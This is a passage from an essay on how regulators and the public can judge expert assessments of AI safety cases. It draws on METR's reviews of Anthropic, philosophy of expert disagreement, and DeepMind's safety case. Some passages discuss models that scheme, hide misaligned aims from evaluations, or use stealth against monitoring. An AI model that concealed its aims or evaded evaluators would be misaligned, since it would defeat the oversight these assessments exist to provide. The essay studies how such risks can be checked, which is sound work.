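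Hales and the referees agreed on what was missing, so he set out to supply it and did not accuse them of being unable to understand his work. In 2003 he started a project to write out the whole proof in a form that computers could check. He finished it in 2014, and the paper describing it had 22 authors. Readers now have to trust a small program that applies the rules of logic, rather than the referees' stamina, and confirm that the statement it checked is Kepler's conjecture.

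AI has since made this much quicker. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof that this can happen without an outside force. Terence Tao noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) that their proof also has a computer-checkable version.

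The bitter dispute about these results is over credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Unlike in the dispute over the abc conjecture, neither side needs to question the other's ability to judge the proofs, even though the Navier–Stokes proofs are also very hard for people to follow.

The water company could formalise part of its case too. If it wrote each step as strictly as Rushby recommends, a computer could confirm that the top claim follows from the sub-claims. That would end any dispute about the logic, but it wouldn't show that the sub-claims are true. A computer can't prove that a technician tests every tank. The company's claim that the model can do harm only through too much or too little chlorine would also pass, even though it leaves out chlorine by-products, because the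 program checks only inferences.

Engineers can formalise more when the claim they want to prove is about software. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of code in the core of an operating system do what their specification says. The proof took around 20 person-years and assumes that the hardware works. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues even proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, such as how a network responds when the other aircraft is distant and slow.

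Those networks had only 300 artificial neurons each, and their inputs were a few numbers such as distance and speed. Frontier models are vastly larger, but AI is also getting better at writing proofs, so the main obstacle may be that nobody has a mathematical definition of "this model isn't scheming" or "this model could not help someone build a weapon". If somebody proposed one, specialists would disagree about whether it captured what they were worried about. Besides, most claims in an AI safety case are about how people and organisations will behave, or about what a limited set of tests implies for the future. Formalisation can narrow such disputes, but someone still has to judge whether the premises are true.

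### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A relying party usually has to depend on a few people who have seen the evidence for those premises. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good example, partly because METR was open about how much it had to leave out.

Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that the company planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR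 calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models covered, those of 15 July, was low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

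The review was part of a larger investigation, which METR published the same day, 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a small number of requests as too sensitive, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

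Much of the public argument for this estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff said they were working up to 12 times faster, because they had answered with little thought and faster employees don't make the whole company equally faster.

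Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

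For example, Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection to the estimate. Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, the test scores imply a speed-up of only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

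Shlegeris may well be right, and he wasn't questioning Ord's competence. But his reply has much the same effect as "you have misunderstood". Ord made a specific objection to the published argument, and Shlegeris answered that the real argument is one Ord can't examine, however skilled he becomes. Outsiders could still do some checking. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test whether the smaller speed-up relative to other companies undermined METR's finding. He expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced. His result is useful evidence about the scores, but it doesn't show whether METR read the redacted material correctly.

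Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

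The concern about publishing a roadmap is serious, because doing so could be dangerous if the findings are correct. Commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason for withholding information about a possible catastrophe from the public, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were made for which reason. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. That doesn't show that it redacted anything improperly, but it is a reason for someone else to decide what is too dangerous to publish.

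There are still some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. It also contradicted Anthropic's public report on an important point, which an assessor eager to please would have avoided. Soon afterwards, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed its threshold, a judgement based partly on what it expected from its next models. This is reassuring but not independent confirmation, since the two worked from much of the same data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself noted that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

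A shallower review can be much easier to publish. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, so the public could read all of the reviewers' reasoning. However, the reviewers had seen far less than the team that spent eleven weeks inside the company.

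Publishing everything would not have ended the argument either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreements within METR's team. These were qualified people with the same access, so neither secrecy nor lack of skill can fully explain why they differed.

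A second team could at least show how much the estimate depends on METR's own judgement. Anthropic could give it the same material, withhold METR's conclusions until it finished, and let it publish little more than a number and a range. If the second team's estimate were 1.2, the public would know that something was wrong without seeing any confidential material. An estimate of 2 would be encouraging, though two teams with similar training could still make the same mistake.

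## Choosing between experts without being able to check them

A second team that contradicted METR would leave the public to choose between them. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether someone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In Goldman's modern version, a layperson hears two experts contradict each other, has no opinion on the subject worth relying on, and can't become an expert in time. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman disagrees, because someone can have good grounds for thinking that an expert has good reasons without knowing what those reasons are. For example, a juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether a witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is.

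Suppose the regulator deciding on the chlorine model hears from two assessors. A control engineer says the safety case succeeds, but a statistician says it fails because nobody has measured how often the model overdoses the water. Using Goldman's list, the regulator could look at how the two argue with each other, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before.

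### Arguments, ratings and interests

Laypeople can check some of what experts say to each other. If the statistician says the company doesn't report how often the model overdoses, the regulator can ask the engineer for the page where it does. If there is no such page, the statistician is right on that point. But most statements in a technical dispute are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. For those, the regulator can only watch how the argument goes. If the statistician answers everything the engineer says and the engineer never answers the statistician, the statistician probably knows more.

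How well an expert answers critics is a weak sign of competence in disputes over safety cases. One flaw can be enough to sink a case, so the defender has to answer every doubt. If the critic raises forty and the defender has time for ten, a sound case can look bad. A defender whose best evidence is confidential will seem evasive even when right. Goldman also mentions quick and smooth replies as a sign of knowledge, though a shaky one, since well-coached witnesses give them too. Such replies are probably even weaker evidence now that anyone can have an AI model draft a fluent answer in seconds.

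Asking other experts to rate the two assessors helps little, because the regulator then has to decide whose ratings to trust. Goldman proposes starting with a few people whose ability outsiders have verified directly, then extending that trust to the people they train and recommend. For frontier AI, those first people would need to have shown outsiders that they can tell good safety cases from bad ones, and hardly anyone has had the chance. The field is also so small that the raters are likely to be colleagues or rivals of the people they rate.

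An expert's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may not be due to bias, since companies may commission studies mainly of drugs they expect to do well, but a reader who sees only the published results can't tell how much.

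Developers of frontier AI mostly choose their own assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that experts have questioned the assessors' independence for this reason. It also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risk, but SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

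Rules about money don't deal with selection, though. If some competent assessors are more lenient than others, a developer can get a favourable review without influencing anybody, by inviting a lenient assessor.

Goldman's advice to prefer the expert with no known bias helps only if one of the experts has none. The engineer may hope for more work from the water company, and the statistician may have a book coming out about the dangers of AI in public utilities. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder for a layperson to detect. If everyone who assesses AI safety cases depends for their income on people believing that such assessments work, none of them has much reason to question it.

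### When agreement counts

If five more engineers agree with the first, the weight the regulator should give their agreement depends on how they reached it. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that when followers believe whatever their guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief.

Let S mean that the safety case is sound, X that the engineer approves it, and Y that a colleague approves it too. The two approvals together multiply the odds that the case is sound by this likelihood ratio, where the vertical bar means "given":

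P(X and Y | S) / P(X and Y | not S) = ( P(X | S) / P(X | not S) ) × ( P(Y | X and S) / P(Y | X and not S) )

The bracket with only X in it is the value of the engineer's approval alone. The bracket with Y in it is what the colleague's agreement adds. It divides how often the colleague agrees with the engineer when the engineer is right by how often the colleague agrees when the engineer is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1 divided by 1, and the odds don't change. A colleague who agrees 80 percent of the time, whether or not the case is sound, also adds nothing, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. The colleague's agreement is further evidence that the case is sound only if the colleague would have been less likely to agree had it been unsound.

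Suppose the regulator starts with a 50 percent probability that the case is sound, and the engineer approves 80 percent of sound cases and 20 percent of unsound ones. The engineer's approval raises that probability to 80 percent. Approval from five followers who repeat the engineer's verdict leaves it there. Approval from one colleague who is just as good and judges independently raises it to 94 percent. If instead two independent assessors of the same quality reject the case, the probability falls to 20 percent, even though the vote is six to two in favour.

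In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's principle about dependent opinions and argues that its formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. A follower can be informative in at least one way. If a colleague chose to follow this engineer after looking into the past work of ten engineers, that choice is some evidence that the engineer is good. That evidence has no effect in the calculation above only because the calculation treats the engineer's error rates as known, and a real regulator doesn't know them. But the choice counts as evidence only once, however often the colleague repeats the engineer's verdict.

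Real assessors usually fall somewhere between followers and strangers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. METR and an internal Anthropic team each reviewed the report. One of the people behind it said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that both reviewers disagreed with some details or framings but accepted the conclusion.

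The second acceptance, METR's, is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's would be. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) acknowledges that METR had seen a draft of the internal review. Both teams also relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so a badly run test could have misled them both. But METR also had its own measurements of what the models could do, asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and thought some of the report's conclusions might be overconfident. Goldman allows for this kind of agreement, where someone hears another person's reasons, looks for doubts that person missed, and still agrees. METR's agreement should therefore make a reader somewhat more confident in the report. Nobody can tell from a single case how much more, although assessors' skill can sometimes be estimated from how they agree and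 disagree over many cases.

### Track records when disasters are rare

Goldman thinks that track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can check some of an expert's past answers without expertise of their own, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can judge later. Few people could work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject, even if laypeople don't understand how they do it.

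A correct verdict of "safe" is weak evidence of expertise, because "safe" is nearly always the right answer. If one release in 1,000 causes a catastrophe, an assessor who always says "safe" is right 99.9 percent of the time. Goldman points out that a doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. A safety assessor, however, chooses between only two answers.

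A clean record proves little about an assessor's competence. Suppose an assessor has approved 30 releases and none has ended in disaster. If each approved release independently has a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^30, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 9.5 percent. So the record shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about one in ten of the assessor's approvals lead to disaster. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 approvals without a disaster, and someone who approved everything would achieve a rate of one in 1,000 anyway.

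Comparing two assessors is just as hard. Say a careful one stops nine dangerous releases out of ten, so that about one approval in 10,000 ends in disaster, and a careless one approves everything, so that about one in 1,000 does. After 30 approvals, the careful assessor has a 99.7 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 97 percent chance. A clean record is therefore only 1.03 times as likely with the careful assessor. The regulator would need about 3,300 clean approvals for that ratio to reach 20. One or more disasters in the first 30 approvals would be much better evidence, because they are about ten times as likely with the careless assessor, but the regulator would have that evidence only after the harm was done.

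Rejections provide even less evidence, because nobody sees what the release would have done. If the statistician persuades the regulator to keep the model out of the plant, they will probably never find out whether it would have harmed anyone.

Track records are more useful for smaller questions that come up often. Assessors could predict how many times the sensor will need repair in its first year, or what the next model will score on a test, and anyone could check the answers. Specific predictions are also harder to get right by luck. An adviser who had warned about the Nimrod's hot duct would have shown far more skill than one who had called the aircraft unsafe. Someone could also plant faults in a safety case and see which assessors find them. The regulator would still have to judge how far skill at these tasks carries over to foreseeing a disaster that has never happened.

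### Can laypeople judge experts by looking them up?

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful than Goldman. She thinks that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can work out whom to trust on most scientific questions, and she gives criteria for doing so:

- Expertise: she ranks people from the layperson, through scientists in other fields, up to the leaders of the field, using signs such as publications, citations and prizes.
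- Honesty: conflicts of interest, faked data and misleading statistics all count against a person.
- Responsibility: experts should submit their work to their peers and respond to criticism.
- Consensus: the layperson should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, for example from surveys or the statements of scientific academies.

A layperson can often apply the responsibility criterion without following the science. Anderson imagines someone who rejects evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

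Anderson tried her criteria on climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and its links. For instance, she easily found a survey in which 97 percent of the climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it.

Anderson's criteria are much harder to apply to safety cases for AI. The people who rank highest for expertise often work for developers, so they do badly on conflicts of interest. Anderson marks people down for withholding data "for no good reason", but the two sides often dispute whether commercial secrecy or the danger of misuse is a good reason. Responsiveness is easier to see. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. A regulator can take this as a good sign without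 understanding any of the issues, but it shows only that Anthropic answered, and the answers could still be wrong. Anderson admits that a wrong answer can pass her test. The person who rejects evolution would have passed by replying, falsely, that the fossils belonged to reptiles.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. For a safety case, suspending judgement means refusing permission, since the system counts as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. That may be sensible when the stakes are high. She also advises laypeople to accept a consensus despite a handful of dissenters, but this is hard to apply when there are only five qualified assessors, because a handful could be all of them.

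Besides deciding what to believe about the sensor, the regulator has to decide whether to follow the engineer's recommendation. Bennett, in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, distinguishes believing experts from following their recommendations, and argues that following recommendations raises difficulties of its own. A recommendation to approve depends partly on how much risk is worth taking for cheaper water. The engineer could be right about every technical point and still have priorities that the regulator doesn't share.

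Anderson showed that the information is available to laypeople, but her own figures suggest that many don't use it. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of Americans who believed that most scientists think global warming is happening fell from 65 to 50 percent, while scientists were becoming more confident. She partly blames misleading news reports and people's habit of living among and listening to others who share their politics.

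She also cites an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author was quoted as saying that global warming was a high risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same author was quoted as saying that the risk was low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent.

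Some of this may be reasonable, just as the water company could sincerely lose confidence in its critic. But if everyone reasons like this, each side will find that its own experts pass the test. The subjects were members of the American public answering questions about a political controversy. A regulator with time and staff might do better than they did, though a board that stands to profit from a release might do no better.

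### Fields whose results outsiders can't read

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* offers an explanation for why Anderson's methods suit some fields better than others. He calls a field "obvious" if the average adult can see whether its results are any good. Axe-throwing is obvious because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Aeronautical engineering is also obvious, because passengers who can't check the equations still know that aircraft rarely crash. That gives them a reason to trust the field as a whole, and therefore its licences.

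A "subtle" field has no such test. To most people, a good proof in number theory looks much like a bad one. Outsiders may still be able to check a subtle field through its links to an obvious one. Particle physics is obscure, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such links a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise an expert. He thinks morality and art are likely examples, though he doesn't insist that perfect islands exist. He calls a field a cognitive swamp if tests and links exist but are very hard to use, and suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was close to one.

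The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are no use to anyone, because only people who don't need their help can recognise them. Nguyen replies that Cholbi overlooks people who know enough to recognise an expert but still benefit from advice. Nguyen himself has plenty of musical training and asks other musicians for advice all the time. People can even recognise someone better than themselves, such as an adviser who keeps producing arguments they hadn't thought of but find convincing. A board member who knows a little machine learning could pick out a good assessor in the same way.

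But people then choose experts using the same judgement that the experts are supposed to correct. If that judgement is bad, they pick bad experts, who reinforce it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and nobody in it has to be lazy or dishonest. Officials who believed that 30 years of flying proved the Nimrod safe would naturally have been impressed by advisers who believed it too. Two parties with different judgement will choose different experts, so on an island they can't end their dispute by asking one.

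### What outsiders can see of a safety case

Non-experts can check some parts of a safety case much more easily than others. Physical controls are among the easiest. The regulator can stand in the plant and watch a valve shut, or pay somebody to try to change a sensor's alarm setting. A failed attempt proves less than a successful one, but everyone can see whether it succeeded.

Anyone can see when a model completes a task, but when it fails, somebody has to judge whether the testers gave it a fair chance. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examines Anthropic's public evidence on chemical and biological weapons, raises this doubt about a test of designing RNA sequences. The model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had up to two or three hours, at a rate the reviewers estimate at $150 to $250 an hour. A layperson can follow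 that comparison without knowing biology, but can't tell whether more tokens would have changed the model's score.

It is even harder to judge whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon, since nobody can run the real experiment. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that it probably could not, but objected that this conclusion depended mostly on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Outsiders can see many of chemistry's results, which is a good reason to trust a chemist about reactions but a much weaker reason to trust the same chemist's estimate of how much a chatbot would help a team make a chemical weapon. Outsiders probably have no reliable way to tell which experts to trust on this part of a safety case.

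Claims about hidden aims are the hardest for an outsider to check, because a model with no hidden aims and a model that hides them well would behave alike in ordinary use. METR, for example, thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's evaluations, but considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models. An outsider has almost no way to check that judgement. The main indirect check is to test assessors on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have hidden aims, because the researchers know what the assessors ought to find.

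A relying party can extend trust from questions it can check to questions it can't if both call on the same abilities. Nguyen describes someone with a blind spot about race who relies on a friend whose moral judgement is good wherever the two can compare judgements. A director might similarly trust METR about hidden aims because METR (2026) made good objections to Anthropic's staff survey, several of which the director could follow. But finding the flaw in a questionnaire and finding a hidden aim in a neural network may not have much in common beyond requiring care and honesty.

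## Deep disagreement about standards, tested on an AI safety case

A regulator can check the control engineer's and the statistician's records, interests and ways of arguing and still find them equally credible. Each assessor then knows that someone just as well informed, and just as able to judge the question, has reached the opposite verdict. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and disagree about how far peers should move towards each other's views. Their answers matter for disputes over competence because the easiest way for an assessor to avoid moving is to decide that the other person was never a peer.

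### Disagreement between equals

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen sorts the answers into two camps. Conciliatory views hold that people should often become much less confident when a peer disagrees with them, while steadfast views hold that they may often stay about as confident as before. In Christensen's main example, two friends work out in their heads what each owes for a restaurant meal. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, a calculator showed that each was right about equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Even most opponents of conciliation accept that the friend who got $43 should now be hardly more confident of that answer than of $45.

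In Christensen's view, the camps disagree about whether people may use their own reasoning about a question when they judge someone who disagrees with them about it. Christensen thinks they may not, and calls this principle Independence. Without it, the first friend could reason that the share is $43, so the other friend must have miscalculated and the disagreement can be ignored. A layperson could dismiss a roomful of experts in the same way.

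The water company did something similar when it doubted the critic's competence because it was confident in its own case. Under Independence, the company would first have to set aside its reasoning about the sensor, and would then rate the critic about as highly as the regulator did. The company reached its lower opinion by Bayes' rule, so anyone who thinks it was entitled to that opinion has to reject Independence, at least in cases like this one. A steadfast philosopher would probably be happy to reject it, since the company had tested the sensor and the results are still evidence after the critic objects.

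The philosopher Thomas Kelly raises this kind of objection with a case that Christensen discusses at length. Two peers, Right and Wrong, look at evidence that makes a claim 20 percent likely. Right gives it 20 percent and Wrong gives it 80. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 percent, and the original evidence no longer seems to affect their conclusion. Christensen replies that conciliation only tells people how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement itself. Wrong still has every original reason to go down to 20 percent and is still at fault for misreading them, while Right has responded sensibly to misleading evidence, namely Wrong's disagreement.

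That seems correct about who is to blame, but it doesn't help a regulator, who hears "50 percent" from both and can't see that they ever differed. The regulator would do better to have assessors record their verdicts both before and after they confer.

The best argument for giving a peer's view equal weight is in Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races, and one of them decides to be 70 percent confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that the other is a worse judge, although nobody has checked any results. Reaching the conclusion this way would be absurd even if it happened to be true.

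Elga does not think people must therefore give up their opinions on every controversial subject. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion and many connected moral and factual questions. If Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the connected questions, and so doesn't regard her as a peer. If Ann sets those questions aside too, she has set aside so much that there may be no fact about how good a judge she takes Beth to be.

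Safety cases for AI are prone to this problem. A safety engineer and a machine-learning researcher who disagree about whether tests can prove a model safe probably also disagree about how useful a list of hazards is, how much documentation is enough, and whether a neural network has a design at all. If they set all of that aside, they can still judge each other's honesty and arithmetic, but very little that bears on safety cases. Independence may be a good rule even if it leaves them unable to decide who is competent to judge the safety case.

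Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the equal weight view also gives its own supporters a reason to become less confident of it, because able philosophers reject it. A regulator therefore shouldn't impose the view on assessors as if it were settled, though the disagreement doesn't show that it is false.

### Fogelin's argument

Elga's Ann and Beth at least know what they disagree about. In some disputes the two sides don't even accept the same things as reasons. The standard account of these is Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, a reprint of a paper from 1985. Its argument has roughly five steps:

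1. To argue with people is to offer them grounds that ought to move them, and grounds can do that only if they accept those grounds or accept some way of checking them.
2. Arguing therefore needs a shared background of beliefs, preferences and procedures for settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, because both trust the record book.
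3. Some disagreements come from a clash within that background, between what Fogelin calls framework propositions.
4. In such a disagreement, what one side offers as a ground is not a ground for the other.
5. So argument cannot resolve it, even if both sides are unbiased, consistent and precise.

Fogelin's examples are abortion and racial quotas. Opponents of quotas assume that only individuals can have moral claims, whereas supporters assume that groups can have them too. The two sides could agree on every historical fact and statistic and still disagree about quotas. Fogelin also considers trying to resolve such disputes by stating the framework propositions openly and arguing about them directly. He thinks this fails because each proposition is tied to others. "The foetus is a person", for example, may depend on a whole system of beliefs and practices that support one another.

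Fogelin says that to call people pig-headed is to accuse them of resisting reasons whose force they would recognise if they had less at stake. The accusation makes sense only where the two sides share some ground. The same is probably true of calling someone incompetent. If the critic has made a mistake only by the company's standards, calling the critic incompetent just restates the disagreement. Fogelin quotes Wittgenstein's remark that when two irreconcilable principles meet, "each man declares the other a fool and heretic".

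The last step is the weak one, because two people can lack common ground on one point and have plenty elsewhere. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, objects that Fogelin asserts, without really arguing for it, that these disputes are irresolvable. Melchior also argues that people who disagree about abortion or quotas can appeal to more basic shared moral principles.

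Henderson finds two readings of Fogelin's pessimism. Epistemologists have mostly taken Fogelin to mean that framework principles by their nature make rational argument impossible, but scholars of argumentation think the problem he describes is that the two sides lack common ground. The second reading is much more hopeful, since people can look for common ground or build it. Safety engineers and AI researchers have barely begun to work together, so it is too early to conclude that they can't.

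Other critics say that two sides can always resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgement. Melchior finds this implausible where one side is plainly more reasonable, as when a geologist and a creationist disagree about the age of the Earth. Suspending judgement on a safety case also favours the case's critics, because it amounts to refusing permission, which is what they wanted.

### Two theories of what makes a disagreement deep

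*What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) describes a theory that deep disagreements are about "hinge commitments". The term comes from Wittgenstein's idea that we must hold some certainties fixed, such as that the Earth has existed for a long time or that memory is generally reliable, in order to question or doubt anything else. The theory explains why deep disagreements spread. Someone who thinks that the Earth is 6,000 years old will also disagree with geologists about fossils, mountains and radiocarbon dating. The theory also allows for disagreement by proxy, where a quarrel about the age of one rock is really about the age of the Earth.

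The theory has more trouble explaining what the two sides are doing when they argue. Some of its supporters think hinge commitments can't be justified at all, which would mean both sides are mistaken in thinking they are giving reasons. Others think people are entitled to trust their hinges by default, without evidence. But creationists and geologists do present evidence to each other, or believe they do.

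The rival theory holds that deep disagreements are about basic principles for finding things out. In the philosopher Michael Lynch's version, which Melchior sets out, a disagreement is deep if it meets four conditions. The two sides share a goal, such as true beliefs about a subject. Their principles recommend different methods, which can give incompatible results. They share no further principle that would settle the matter. Each side can defend its principle only by relying on it, like someone who uses memory to check that memory is reliable.

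Ranalli prefers this theory but doubts that it can cover every kind of deep disagreement, and finds both theories inadequate as they stand. Lynch's version seems to fit safety cases better. The claim that tests can show that a model lacks an ability is a principle about which method to trust, though hardly anyone would consider it as basic as the existence of the Earth. The idea of proxy disagreement is still useful, because a long argument over whether eleven tests were enough may really be about whether any number of tests could be enough.

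Klemens Kappel has a looser account. As Melchior quotes him, people in a deep disagreement have some local dispute, but have also come to disagree more generally about what evidence is relevant, what makes an argument good and how to investigate the subject. They could also disagree about how to choose between methods.

Melchior would drop the notion of deep disagreement. Fogelin introduced it as a technical term, so we can't check a theory of it against an ordinary concept, as we can with knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what it is, which cases are typical and whether people can resolve it. Melchior would rather study particular kinds of disagreement, above all those that people can't resolve rationally. A disagreement can be rationally irresolvable in two senses. In the objective sense, no rule of rationality would bring the two sides together. In the subjective sense, each side follows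 its own beliefs about evidence and rationality, and these beliefs overlap too little for the two sides to agree, even if one side's beliefs are false.

This is a good objection to theories that claim to have found the true nature of deep disagreement, but it is less of a problem for anyone who stipulates a meaning and says how to apply it. Here, a disagreement is deep if it rests on conflicting basic standards of evidence or reasoning, so that neither side's reasons count as reasons for the other. This is close to Melchior's subjective sense, which is also the one that matters to a regulator with two stubborn assessors.

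### A test for depth

A disagreement is usually deep in this sense if the two sides would still disagree when they had all the same evidence and neither had made a mistake, and if there is no possible finding that both would accept as decisive.

Suppose a critic of the water company says the sensor trials used the wrong kind of chlorine. The company can check its records, and either the critic or the company will turn out to have made a mistake. Another critic says nobody knows how often the model overdoses the water. The company might think this doesn't matter, but both would accept a year of measurements as settling how often it happens. Neither disagreement is deep. A third critic says no number of trials can justify relying on a sensor unless somebody understands why it works, while the company thinks 50,000 successful trials would be plenty. This disagreement is deep because the two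 could share every document, make no errors and still disagree, and no trial result would settle it.

It helps to ask the second question about results against the sensor as well as results in its favour. The company and the third critic would both give up on the sensor if it missed ten overdoses in a row, so a finding against it could settle their dispute, even though no trial result in its favour could. In disputes about whether a model is safe, too, the two sides probably often agree on what failure would look like but not on what success would look like.

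People can also be wrong about what would change their minds. Someone who promises to accept a result may find fault with the experiment once the result is in. An answer written down before the experiment is harder to go back on. A disagreement may also be impossible to resolve for now without being deep, because nobody can yet obtain the finding that would settle it.

### The DeepMind safety case and its reviewers

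Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case suits this test because outside reviewers published detailed objections to it. In the first branch of its argument, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need both stealth on a level with the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness means some knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people are using it. In the second branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

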